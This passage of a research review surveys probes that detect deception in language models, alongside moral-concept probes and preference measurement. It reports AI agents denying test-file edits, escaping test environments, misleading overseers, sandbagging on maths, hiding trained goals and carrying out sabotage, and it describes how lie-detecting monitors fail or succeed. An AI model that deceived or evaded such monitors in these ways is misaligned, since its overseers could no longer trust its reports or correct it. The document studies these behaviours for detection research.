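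**Model organisms.** A model trained to lie by claiming that the sky is green might come to believe the claim, or might just produce the sentence without believing it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to lie and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about, so they trained 13 new models that state the hidden belief in their reasoning and act on it in new tasks. One of them, trained to believe that its user is a woman, used feminine endings when translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

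Three detectors that do not read the reasoning had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when researchers simply told the underlying models to lie. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. On the new models, two detectors from earlier work fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and a new probe reached 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. They acknowledge that this is circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is already a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies they already have some way to detect.

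**Natural cases.** When an agent edits a test file and then denies doing so, the edit is evidence of what it knew. Smith and colleagues are hopeful about studying such behaviour, though it often has more possible explanations than a constructed example. In 2025 they thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent incidents in which autonomous agents escaped their test environments and tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object. These incidents provide better material, but researchers still have to determine in each case whether the agent was deceiving anybody or just stubbornly trying to finish its task.

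A probe trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones, since machine learning methods often generalise further than expected. Smith and colleagues do not deny this, but they object that nobody can check it without clear examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want such a check before delaying a product because of a probe's alarm.

### Honest text that sets off the probes

Strategic deception is hard to label, but researchers can easily produce text that looks deceptive and clearly isn't. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) used such text to test two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built for Llama 3.3 70B. One had been trained on the paired instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie.

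In the new tests, the model said false things openly or repeated someone else's lie as part of a harmless task. It completed factual statements sarcastically, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only", or spoke as a medieval peasant or a visiting alien. In other tests it played an actor rehearsing a student's excuse ("My grandmother had urgent surgery last week"), or paraphrased or translated a liar's words. All of these responses counted as honest, so any alarm was a false positive.

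Both probes flagged between 87 and 100 percent of responses in the tests of sarcasm, wrong answers and rehearsed lines. They did much better on the alien, the paraphrases and the translations, flagging less than 36 percent of responses in each. For the medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96 percent and the other probe flagged 4 percent.

Neither probe can reliably detect an intent to deceive, because a model that announces a game of wrong answers isn't trying to fool anyone. It is less clear what they do detect. If they responded to false content alone, the translated lies should have set them off as often as the rehearsed ones. Perhaps it matters that an actor speaks the lie in the first person, while a translator passes it on. The alien may have caused few alarms partly because some of its answers were true, such as that Russia is the largest country on Earth.

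None of these responses were deceptive, so the tests do not show whether the probes would score real lies higher than sarcasm. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues also warn that the results may not hold for other probes, training data or models.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes from earlier work more widely, using 8,916 human-reviewed responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. A probe can appear to work when all the false answers come from the conspiracy theorist and all the true ones from an ordinary assistant, because it only needs to recognise the character.

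### One kind of deception or many

Even with perfect labels, a probe can generalise only if different acts of deception share something inside the model. Smith and colleagues draw an analogy to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. The program's search may find each attack separately, without any internal state that represents "attack".

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues tested how much deceptive behaviours have in common in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). They used the same kind of paired instructions as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, but wrote a separate pair for each of 16 types of deception, including evasion, bluffing, forgery and white lies. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of responses from Gemma 2 9B. They measured each probe's performance by AUC, the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one.

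| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Original honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Single probe that did best on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure overestimates practical performance, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how it did. They therefore also picked the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45 percent of trials, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance, so the advantage of specialised probes is not just luck.

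They also wrote new scenarios for each type of deception, to test whether a probe works best on the type it was built for. The matched probe ranked in the top three of the 16 specialised probes for its own type in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. It beat the original probe in 12. Specialisation therefore helps, but in half of the cases at least three other probes did better than the matched one. For some types, such as evasion and forgery, many of the probes did well, which Natarajan and colleagues take as a sign that the probes partly share a general signal of deceptive intent.

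Natarajan and colleagues have weaker evidence that this signal is *intent*. In their analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5 percent. They conclude that the probes capture the intention to deceive and not the content. But the honest and deceptive training examples differ only in their instructions, so the instructions should matter most whatever the probe has learned, even if it detects role-play rather than intent.

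In one example, the model was instructed to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the crashes of its 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but the probe built for overt lies correctly classified it as honest.

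Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So nearly every dataset contains some signal that separates its deceptive responses from its honest ones almost perfectly, but the instruction-based probes show that much of this signal does not carry over to other datasets.

### Labelling lies that the transcript cannot reveal

The most favourable evidence for deception probes comes from *Telling FIBS*. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not try to detect intent. Their target is the knowing falsehood, a response containing a statement *s* that the model believes to be false:

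Bel(not *s* | *C*)

*C* stands for everything in the conversation before the response. By this definition, a knowing falsehood can even be true, if the model is mistaken about the facts. The researchers accept any of three grounds for attributing a belief to the model:

- The conversation contains clear evidence, such as a test report showing a failure.
- The model states the belief reliably once the researchers remove whatever was pressing it to say otherwise.
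- The model did well in training that it could not have mastered without taking on the belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual if the evidence against it is in the conversation, so anyone who reads the transcript can label the response. They call all other falsehoods introspective. A model's false denial that it has a hidden goal is introspective, since another model could say the same words truthfully.

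The new probes were trained on about 153,000 transcripts, nearly all labelled from the transcript or from well-known facts. In most of them, the model gives an answer, and the user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" Only the last reply determines the label. If the earlier answer was a lie, "no" is honest and "yes" is a falsehood, and the reverse holds if it was honest. A transcript full of lies is therefore as likely to end honestly as dishonestly. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising a sinister tone or a fictional setting, which may have misled the probes in the sarcasm and rehearsal tests. Those tests would be a good check on the new probes.

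The researchers also used more flexible probes than the usual linear ones. Some combine activations from six layers and many word positions. To score a conversation, they insert both possible answers to the follow-up question and compare the results:

contrast = score("Yes") − score("No")

If the model has lied and the question is whether it responded truthfully, "yes" should look more like a falsehood than "no".

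In one set of tests, agents had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. On SHADE-Arena, a collection of such scenarios, the best probe reached an AUC of 98.7 percent, against 97.7 percent for the best language model that monitored only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at the strict thresholds developers would need in practice. With false alarms limited to 1 percent of harmless steps, the best probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. The probe was also far cheaper to run.

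The text monitors could not see the agent's secret instructions, while the agent's activations may reflect them. But a probe that detected only the instructions would have raised false alarms from the start of a run, because the researchers counted steps before the sabotage began as harmless. The probes' success on these long, realistic tasks is impressive given that they were trained mostly on short, artificial conversations. It shows that they can detect sabotage an agent was instructed to carry out, but not how well they would detect sabotage an agent chose by itself.

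For introspective falsehoods, Hollinsworth and colleagues used three tests. In one, a model gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question all ten times, then changed it after seeing a hint. The probes had to tell whether an answer matched the model's original belief, and the best ones were close to perfect on all but the smaller models. In another, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with false official claims. Every type of probe reached an AUC of at least 98 percent on all models except the smallest. The wording of official claims may have made this test easier, since a separate language model could label the answers from the text.

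The test with hidden goals comes closest to a case where only the model could reveal the lie. It used eight models trained to pursue a goal and deny it, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have, then removed the written reasoning. The AUC was between 90.4 and 99.7 percent on five of the eight models, 81 and 83 percent on the two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 63 percent on the one that deliberately does badly at maths. Cooney and colleagues' probes had mostly failed on these models. The studies used different measures, but the contrast suggests that the earlier probes failed largely because of narrow training rather than because the models' activations held no information about the lie.

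A much simpler method did equally well, however. After asking the model whether it had responded truthfully, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies:

log *p*(admits lying) − log *p*(denies lying)

The median AUC of this measure over the eight models was 91.3 percent, compared with 90.8 percent for the main probe. A model can deny its goal and still give "no, I was not truthful" a higher probability than an honest model would. The probes clearly detected something real about these lies, but a researcher could have found most of it without reading activations. Zhong and colleagues' work on hidden decision rules had also shown the need to compare interpretability tools with simply asking the model.

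### What the design settles about belief and motive

*Telling FIBS* addresses changed belief more directly than the other two labelling problems. If a test report in the conversation shows a failure and the agent says that everything passed, researchers do not need to assume that a belief carried over from somewhere else. The labels are less reliable in the tests with hints, where the hint was an answer key. A model that sees an answer key may actually change its belief, and its new answer would then be honest even though the researchers label it deceptive.

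Because its definition leaves out motives, the design avoids the question of conditioned responses. For the models with hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only denials that a monitor of the model's reasoning had identified as lies. The denials are therefore less likely to be reflexive, but the method again depends on written reasoning. The design also doesn't resolve the problem of role-play, because many training examples come from models that researchers told to lie or to play a disreputable character, and these falsehoods count as knowing whether or not the model was trying to deceive anyone.

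In its weakest results, the probe disagreed with the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right about the model that does badly at maths, because in that context the model may not believe it has the goal. In support, they report that the AUC rose to 93 percent once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. They give a similar explanation for a model trained to steer business customers, but not free users, towards a certain cloud provider. The model denied having this goal to both groups. With business customers, the probe caught 94 percent of the false denials while flagging 2 percent of the honest ones. With free users, it flagged 2 percent of each, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users the model takes on a different persona that "believes" it has no such goal.

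Both explanations are plausible, and the predicted rise to 93 percent might not have occurred. But researchers who re-examine the labels only where the probe does badly will tend to overestimate its accuracy. To avoid this, they would have to check the labels behind the scores of 90 percent and higher just as closely, since a wrong label can agree with a probe by accident.

Researchers could learn more about motive by adapting the test of the sceptical owner and telling the agent with the failing test that its user has already seen the log. An agent that lies to win approval has no reason to continue lying, while one with a trained habit of reporting success would probably still report it. Smith and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind, in which small changes to a scenario alter what the model believes about its audience. A change in behaviour would be evidence against a trained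 habit, but it wouldn't rule out role-play, because an agent playing a character might also change its story to fit the new scene.

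## Probes for moral concepts

Moral probes rely on labels from people because researchers can't use a test log to determine whether breaking a promise is wrong. These labels record different things in different datasets.

### What the labels record

Some labels come from human annotators, who read a text and judge whether the act in it is wrong or which moral concern the text expresses. When several annotators label the same text, researchers often keep only the majority's answer, so an act that three of five annotators call wrong gets the same label as an act that all five call wrong.

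Other labels reflect an author's reading of an ethical theory. ETHICS, a 2021 benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues, has parts named after deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue ethics (character), justice and commonsense morality. In the utilitarian part, the label records which of two scenarios is more pleasant. In the virtue part, it records whether a behaviour reflects a particular trait. For someone who returns a lost wallet, for example, the label would be yes for "honest" and no for "greedy". A person could answer both kinds of question correctly without calling any act right or wrong.

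The accuracy of a moral probe therefore measures its agreement with a dataset's labels. A high score on the virtue part is evidence of a concept of virtue only to the extent that the labels capture that concept.

### Five ethical theories in six models

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) asked whether models represent the five theories separately or reduce them to one scale from bad to good. They studied six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They turned every ETHICS scenario into a question with the answers (A) and (B), recorded the activation at the end of the prompt, and trained a separate linear probe for each theory. In Llama 3.3 70B, the virtue probe reached about 95 percent on new virtue scenarios, and the utilitarian probe reached about 84 percent on new utilitarian scenarios.

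Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other theories' scenarios. The deontology probe scored 0.67 on virtue, while the commonsense probe scored 0.51 on justice, about the same as guessing. The probes gave confident predictions even when they were mostly wrong. Xu and colleagues reason that if a model had only one scale from bad to good, every probe would work about equally well on every dataset. Because the probes transferred unevenly, they conclude that models represent the theories distinctly, though with shared features.

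They also looked for conflict between theories. If the deontology probe gives a scenario the probability *p*(d) and the utilitarian probe gives it *p*(u), the conflict score is

*C* = |*p*(d) − *p*(u)| × min{*c*(d), *c*(u)}, where *c* = 2|*p* − 0.5|

The second factor is the confidence of the less confident probe. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10, the score is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. With 0.95 and 0.45, it is only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, because the utilitarian probe's probability is close to 0.5.

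The researchers took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of this score, had the model answer each one ten times and measured how much its choices varied. Variation correlated with conflict in all three models reported: 0.36 in Mistral 7B, 0.32 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.29 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A correlation of 0.36 means that one quantity accounts for about 13 percent of the variance in the other. Leaving out the middle half of the scenarios probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is across all of them.

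A high score also may not mean a moral conflict. The utilitarian probe learned to compare two scenarios for pleasantness, but most ETHICS prompts describe only one. If a probe is confidently wrong outside its own dataset, two probes can disagree strongly just because one of them doesn't apply to the prompt.

### What the later checks found

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran further checks and reported them in its limitations section. They reworded test scenarios without changing the meaning, and the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly. A wrongness probe should give similar scores to "she broke her promise to meet him" and "she had promised to meet him but stayed at home". These probes evidently relied in part on the benchmark's wording.

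Steering along the probes' directions changed how often the model chose option A or option B but did not make its answers more accurate. Xu and colleagues report both checks without figures, so it's hard to say how bad the failures were.

The steering result suggests that the probes may have learned which letter the model is about to give. Every prompt asks for (A) or (B), and the probes read the activation just before the model answers. If the model usually answers correctly, a probe can predict the label from that letter. For the utilitarian pairs, the researchers randomised which scenario came first, but this only stops a probe from succeeding by always choosing one letter. The model must still work out its answer somewhere, and may use moral concepts to do so, but a direction for the letter A would not represent such a concept.

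Scenario difficulty is another, simpler possible explanation for the link between conflict and unstable answers. A long or ambiguous scenario could make the probes disagree and make the model's answers vary, without either causing the other. Xu and colleagues did not control for difficulty.

### Does the uneven transfer survive?

Xu and colleagues maintain that the transfer pattern holds despite these problems, because it is descriptive and does not depend on any causal claim. They add that memorised surface cues would have produced uniform transfer.

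The accuracy figures stand, but I don't think they show that the representations are distinct. Probes that relied on surface cues would transfer uniformly only if those cues were the same in every dataset, and they were not. The deontology prompts pair a scenario with an excuse and ask whether the scenario should occur. The virtue prompts pair a behaviour with a trait and ask whether they match. Both have two parts that may or may not fit together, which could explain why the deontology probe did fairly well on virtue. Similar wording can't explain everything, since transfer failed between the datasets that ask "Is this morally acceptable?" and "Is this scenario just?", which are also alike.

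That failure could be due to a shifted threshold. Suppose a probe calls an act wrong when its score is above 0, and scores in its own dataset run from −2 to 2. If the style of another dataset raises every score by 5, the probe will confidently call every act wrong. If half the acts are wrong, it will be right about half the time, even if the wrong acts still score higher than the others. This would produce the same chance accuracy and high confidence seen with commonsense and justice, even if both datasets lay along a single scale.

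*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained moral probes on short declarative sentences and tested them on narrative dilemmas. The probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance as classifiers. But every probe's direction scored the moral text higher than a matched neutral text in more than 95 percent of pairs, a comparison that requires no threshold.

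Researchers could score the ETHICS probes in the same way, by whether they rank wrong acts above permissible ones, to see how much of the uneven transfer is due to thresholds. They could also ask all five questions about the same acts, so that theory and wording no longer vary together. Until then, the results are better evidence that ETHICS probes should not be used outside their own datasets than that models represent the theories separately.

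### Holding the verb fixed

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much of a moral probe's success could come from a few loaded words. One dataset contained 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Probes on OLMo-2 1B reached about 95 percent accuracy after only 4,000 steps of training, but a classifier based only on which words occurred in each sentence reached 86 percent.

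Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 further pairs in which the action stays the same and the context makes the moral difference. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. In another, a man gives his last loaf of bread to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. The pairs vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the people's roles, and they avoid 47 strongly loaded words such as "murder" and "stole".

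Some word still has to differ within each pair, and the word-based classifier could use that word to reach 63 percent. As a stricter test, Reblitz-Richardson trained both classifiers on three of the four types of pair and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost none of the contrasting words. The probe scored 84.8 percent on average and at least 80 percent on every type, while the word-based classifier fell to 59.8 percent. At the start of the model's training, when its weights were still random, the probe scored only about 55 percent, so the model must have learned something that makes this transfer possible.

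This is much better evidence than accuracy on ordinary moral sentences, but the word-based classifier may be too easy to beat. It doesn't represent "humiliate" and "hurt" as similar, while even a crude language model does. A probe trained on one could generalize to the other by detecting unpleasant words, without combining the verb with its context. That method would fail on the stranger with the loaf, because "hungry" is the less pleasant word but belongs to the better act. A baseline that used the meanings of individual words would show how often such cases matter.

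Reblitz-Richardson argues that transfer between types of pair is a stronger test than several standard controls, but leaves testing on paraphrases, which the ETHICS probes failed, to future work. A probe that transfers between all four types could still fail on paraphrases, because the types share a sentence style that a paraphrase might change. The fixed-verb results also come from a single model with about a billion parameters.

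Equal accuracy can also hide differences between models. Reblitz-Richardson further trained three copies of an early version of the model, one on fairy tales and fables, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on texts by Darwin. Moral probes scored 74 or 75 percent on all three. The researcher then added random noise to the activations until accuracy fell below 60 percent. Corrected for the size of the activations, the noise required was 1.37 for the copy trained on moral statements, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The difference is barely significant, but it suggests that training a model on repeated moral statements may make what the probe reads easier to disrupt without changing the probe's accuracy.

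### Six moral directions and what they share

Most of the remaining evidence relies on moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed. The theory holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. Researchers can use these concerns as labels, for example by marking a text as expressing concern for authority, without deciding whether the text is right.

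In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of six foundations and compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarities should be close to 1 if the model has only a general detector of moral content, and close to 0 if it represents the foundations as unrelated. They averaged 0.26, so the directions were mostly distinct but had something in common.

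Any six probes that separate marked sentences from neutral ones might be slightly similar. To control for this, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average similarity was 0.013 when each sentence had its own matched neutral sentence. It rose to 0.53, higher than the moral probes' similarity, when all six used one common set of neutral sentences.

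The control rules out a general difference between marked and neutral text, but it doesn't show that the common component is moral. The component could instead reflect emotion, because harm, betrayal and degradation are all upsetting, whereas control categories such as tense and topic have no obvious connection. A fairer comparison would use six kinds of emotional but non-moral content, which Reblitz-Richardson names as the main missing control.

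A comparison between datasets gives more reason for doubt. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the foundation directions again from 30 short vignettes that survey participants had sorted by foundation. In a 7-billion-parameter model, each new direction had a similarity of only 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty) with the original direction for the same foundation. By the same method, directions for different foundations within the original dataset were more similar to each other, averaging 0.41 at the layer shown.

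Reblitz-Richardson stresses that all six similarities between datasets were positive. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the datasets probably do agree to some extent. Estimating from five vignettes per foundation adds noise, which lowers the similarity, while the shared neutral sentences probably raise it within a dataset. Even so, a researcher who looked for "the care direction" in this model would find very different directions depending on which examples of care they used.

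The same paper studied 300 dilemmas that set one foundation against another, such as a nurse who breaks hospital rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. About 12 percent of each dilemma direction lay in the plane of its two foundation directions, compared with 4.4 percent for the planes of unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson says in the summary that the model "represents moral tension itself", on the grounds that most of each direction lies outside the plane, but also attributes much of that outside part to differences between narrative and declarative text. The 12 percent is evidence that the dilemmas draw on the foundations, but the rest could be tension, narrative style or noise from training each probe on only 16 pairs.

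### Changing moral answers by steering

Neither of these papers shows that a model uses the directions. Reblitz-Richardson removed and added foundation directions, which had some effect on the model's text, but did not compare them to random directions. The fullest intervention study is *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which covers 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

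Yu and colleagues collected about 200 one-sentence vignettes for each of five moral foundations. Part of each set came from an established collection, and an AI model wrote the rest, which human experts reviewed. For each foundation, they took the average activation on the moral vignettes and subtracted the average on vignettes in which somebody breaks an ordinary social convention. This comparison is stricter than one with neutral sentences, because both kinds of vignette describe somebody breaking a norm.

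The researchers first checked whether the resulting directions could pick out Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same foundation. Across the seven models that had not been further trained as assistants, the median AUC was 0.61 for authority and 0.56 for loyalty, where guessing gives 0.5. They chose the layer that separated the posts best, so these figures are somewhat higher than they would be on new posts. Probes that score near 100 percent on sentences written to illustrate a foundation may therefore be measuring something only weakly detectable in ordinary moral language.

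The steering results were stronger. Adding more of a foundation's direction moved the model's answers to a standard moral foundations questionnaire steadily towards that foundation, and subtracting the direction moved them away. This held for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. In four models, the researchers also steered with the ten SAE features closest to each direction, and the effect was at least as large as the full direction's in 17 of 20 cases.

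Yu and colleagues found that steering changed the models' scores on a questionnaire about Schwartz's basic values. They scored answers relative to the average of each set, which removes a general tendency to agree, since a direction that only made the model agree with everything could also raise its score for loyalty. Steering also moved the models' stated political views in the expected way, with loyalty, authority and sanctity linked to conservatism. These results make it fairly likely that the directions carry content related to the foundations.

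The study doesn't contradict the failed steering with the ETHICS probes, because the two experiments measured different things. Xu and colleagues tested whether steering made answers agree better with the benchmark, while Yu and colleagues tested whether it moved answers the intended way. A direction can move answers as intended without helping a model judge any case correctly.

The SAE features closest to the directions hint at what the directions might represent. The features for authority included one for mentions of government and national leaders and another for the founding of institutions. One for sanctity concerned the religious education of Christian children. Authority and sanctity often come up in these topics, but a text can mention a government without expressing any view on obedience. Some other features, such as those for physical suffering and for bullying and coercion, matched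 the moral concepts more closely. Steering with a mixture of these features could change a questionnaire score through the topics, the moral concerns or both.

The sentiment of the vignettes is another possible influence. Yu and colleagues measured it and found no shift common to all five foundations. But the authority vignettes were the most negative on average, and authority was also the easiest foundation to detect on Reddit. With only five foundations, this may be a coincidence.

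### Sensitivity to framing

If a model's moral judgments depended on incidental details of a prompt, a probe trained on one kind of scenario could easily fail on another. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, looked for signs of such dependence in one model's neurons. They used Transluce, a platform that ranks neurons by how unusually active they are and provides AI-written descriptions of them. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained words such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness".

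About 5 percent of the listed neurons counted as ethics-related for every kind of moral prompt. In 31 versions of the trolley problem, where the model must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five, the first such neuron typically ranked third, compared with ninth in other dilemmas and policy questions. When the prompt asked the model to rank the moral foundations, the first ethics-related neuron ranked 78th, even though the prompt was full of moral vocabulary. The researchers suggest that the setting and the task determine which features rank highest, and that the model then reaches its answer within that frame.

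Dasdan and colleagues rightly present this as a hypothesis. They recorded one answer per prompt, used no non-moral prompts for comparison, and did not intervene on any neuron. A neuron described as responding to pulling levers ranked high in 7 of 16 prompts that all involved a lever, but in only 1 of 15 prompts that varied the switching mechanism. We would expect this pattern from a neuron that responds to the word "lever", whether or not it affects the verdict. The ranking in the trolley problems also depended heavily on a single neuron. Without that neuron's ethics label, the first neuron labelled as ethics-related typically ranked sixth or seventh instead of third.

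The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 trolley problems and doing nothing in one, and it gave no clear recommendation in the other 11. It would sacrifice one wealthy person to save five homeless people, but not one homeless person to save five wealthy people. The model answered each prompt only once, so this difference could be due to chance.

Even a reliable difference would be hard to classify. Someone who thinks all lives count equally would call it sensitivity to framing, while someone who gives priority to the worst off might call it a moral judgment. Researchers have to decide that a detail is morally irrelevant before they can treat it as a nuisance attribute. Some other prompts raise the same issue, since the ways of stopping the trolley included bribing a bystander and deceiving the driver. Paraphrases that keep the facts the same mostly avoid this issue.

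### A moral model small enough to analyse

A smaller network might avoid some of these uncertainties. The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people around the world chose whom a driverless car should spare when it could not save everyone. Researchers trained a two-layer transformer on these choices, and it predicts about 77 percent of them correctly.

Whether 77 percent is good depends on how much people disagreed. If 90 percent of participants made the same choice in half of the dilemmas and 60 percent did in the other half, a predictor that always named the majority's choice would be right only 75 percent of the time, the average of 90 and 60. A network could therefore have learned to predict the majority's choice almost perfectly and still mispredict many individual choices.

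Suppose researchers traced every step of such a network and found that it assigns each person a value, perhaps a higher one for a child than for an old person, and spares the side with the larger total. They could then train a probe for the number of lives saved and check against the network's weights whether the probe had picked up age instead. Nobody can do this for the moral probes in Llama or OLMo. The network would also be a better test case than one with moral rules written by a programmer, because it would have learned its rule from real human choices.

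Even a small network may not have a single correct interpretation, as the many interpretations of tiny exclusive-or networks show. A complete analysis would explain only how the network predicts people's choices. It would not show whether a child's life should count for more, or whether a language model that was also trained on arguments against weighing lives by age computes its answer in the same way.

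## Measuring a model's preferences from its choices and activations

Researchers can label a model's preferences using its own choices, whereas labels for moral concepts have to come from people. If a model chooses to write a poem rather than sort invoices, that is evidence about its preference, even if people would choose differently. Researchers can record thousands of such choices, hold some back, and check whether a method predicts them.

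But a choice also depends on the wording of the question, the order of the options and the character the model is playing. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) describes two extreme cases. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, when told to act as a budget-conscious student, chose by price alone.

### From choices to utility scores

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and allowed them to answer only "A" or "B". It asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers to estimate the probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

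They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more the model favours the outcome. Because a model's answers vary, they treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50 percent and larger differences into probabilities closer to 100 percent. A fitting procedure searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

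Suppose a model chooses writing a poem over sorting invoices 69 percent of the time, and sorting invoices over writing spam 84 percent of the time. If every variance is ½, the square root of the sum of two variances is 1. Since Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, the poem scores 0.5 more than the invoices, and the invoices score 1 more than the spam. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the invoices to 0, the poem to 0.5 and the spam to −1.

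We have not yet used the model's choices between the poem and the spam. These scores predict that it will choose the poem Φ(1.5) ≈ 93 percent of the time. If it does, a single scale describes all three choices. If the model usually prefers the spam to the poem, its preferences go in a circle and no set of scores can fit them.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the preferences of 23 models over 500 outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Utilities also fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Linear probes could predict these utilities from activations, and in larger models the probes' predictions matched the choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. The researchers concluded that these models have value systems. In one disturbing example,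 they calculated from choices involving different numbers of lives that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

However, coherent scores don't show that the values are the model's own. A model that always answered as it thought a typical person would could also produce a coherent ranking.

### Objections to reading the scores as preferences

Asking each question with the options in both orders can hide a model's bias toward one position. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) compares this to a multiple-choice test in which a student always ticks the first box without reading the questions. If half of the papers list the options in reverse order, each answer gets half of the ticks, and the student appears undecided. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" 20 times out of 20 in both orders, so its score was exactly 50 percent.

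When Won and colleagues tested Opus through a subscription client, it gave mostly the same letter in both orders of the options on 11 of 18 dilemmas. This fell to 4 of 18 when they let it reason first. A model with no preference would give mostly the same letter in both orders on about a third of the dilemmas by chance. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the number of such dilemmas next to any preference score. Choosing by letter makes real preferences look like indifference, but it could hardly create the strong, consistent rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found.

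Those rankings also held up when Mazeika and colleagues changed the language, the wording or the labels of the options. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) changed the task. Five models chose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no surrounding task. The overall order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average, 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

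Comparisons of *how much* a model prefers things were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities differed by a factor of 2.47 between the two most extreme of the five contexts. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it was writing a news article. Trhlik and colleagues do not try to determine whether the context changes the model's preferences or its guess about what the user wants to read. Either way, an exchange rate between lives measured in one context may not hold in another.

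A ranking may also have little to do with what a model does outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted held-out choices with 94 percent accuracy. They then asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

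Judges who did not know which outcome each text was written for preferred the text for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, since judges preferred the text written after a direct appeal for effort 77 percent of the time. The models also took the sponsor into account, because they wrote worse texts when the money would go to a harmful cause. The utilities predicted choices very well but did not work as incentives, at least for short writing tasks.

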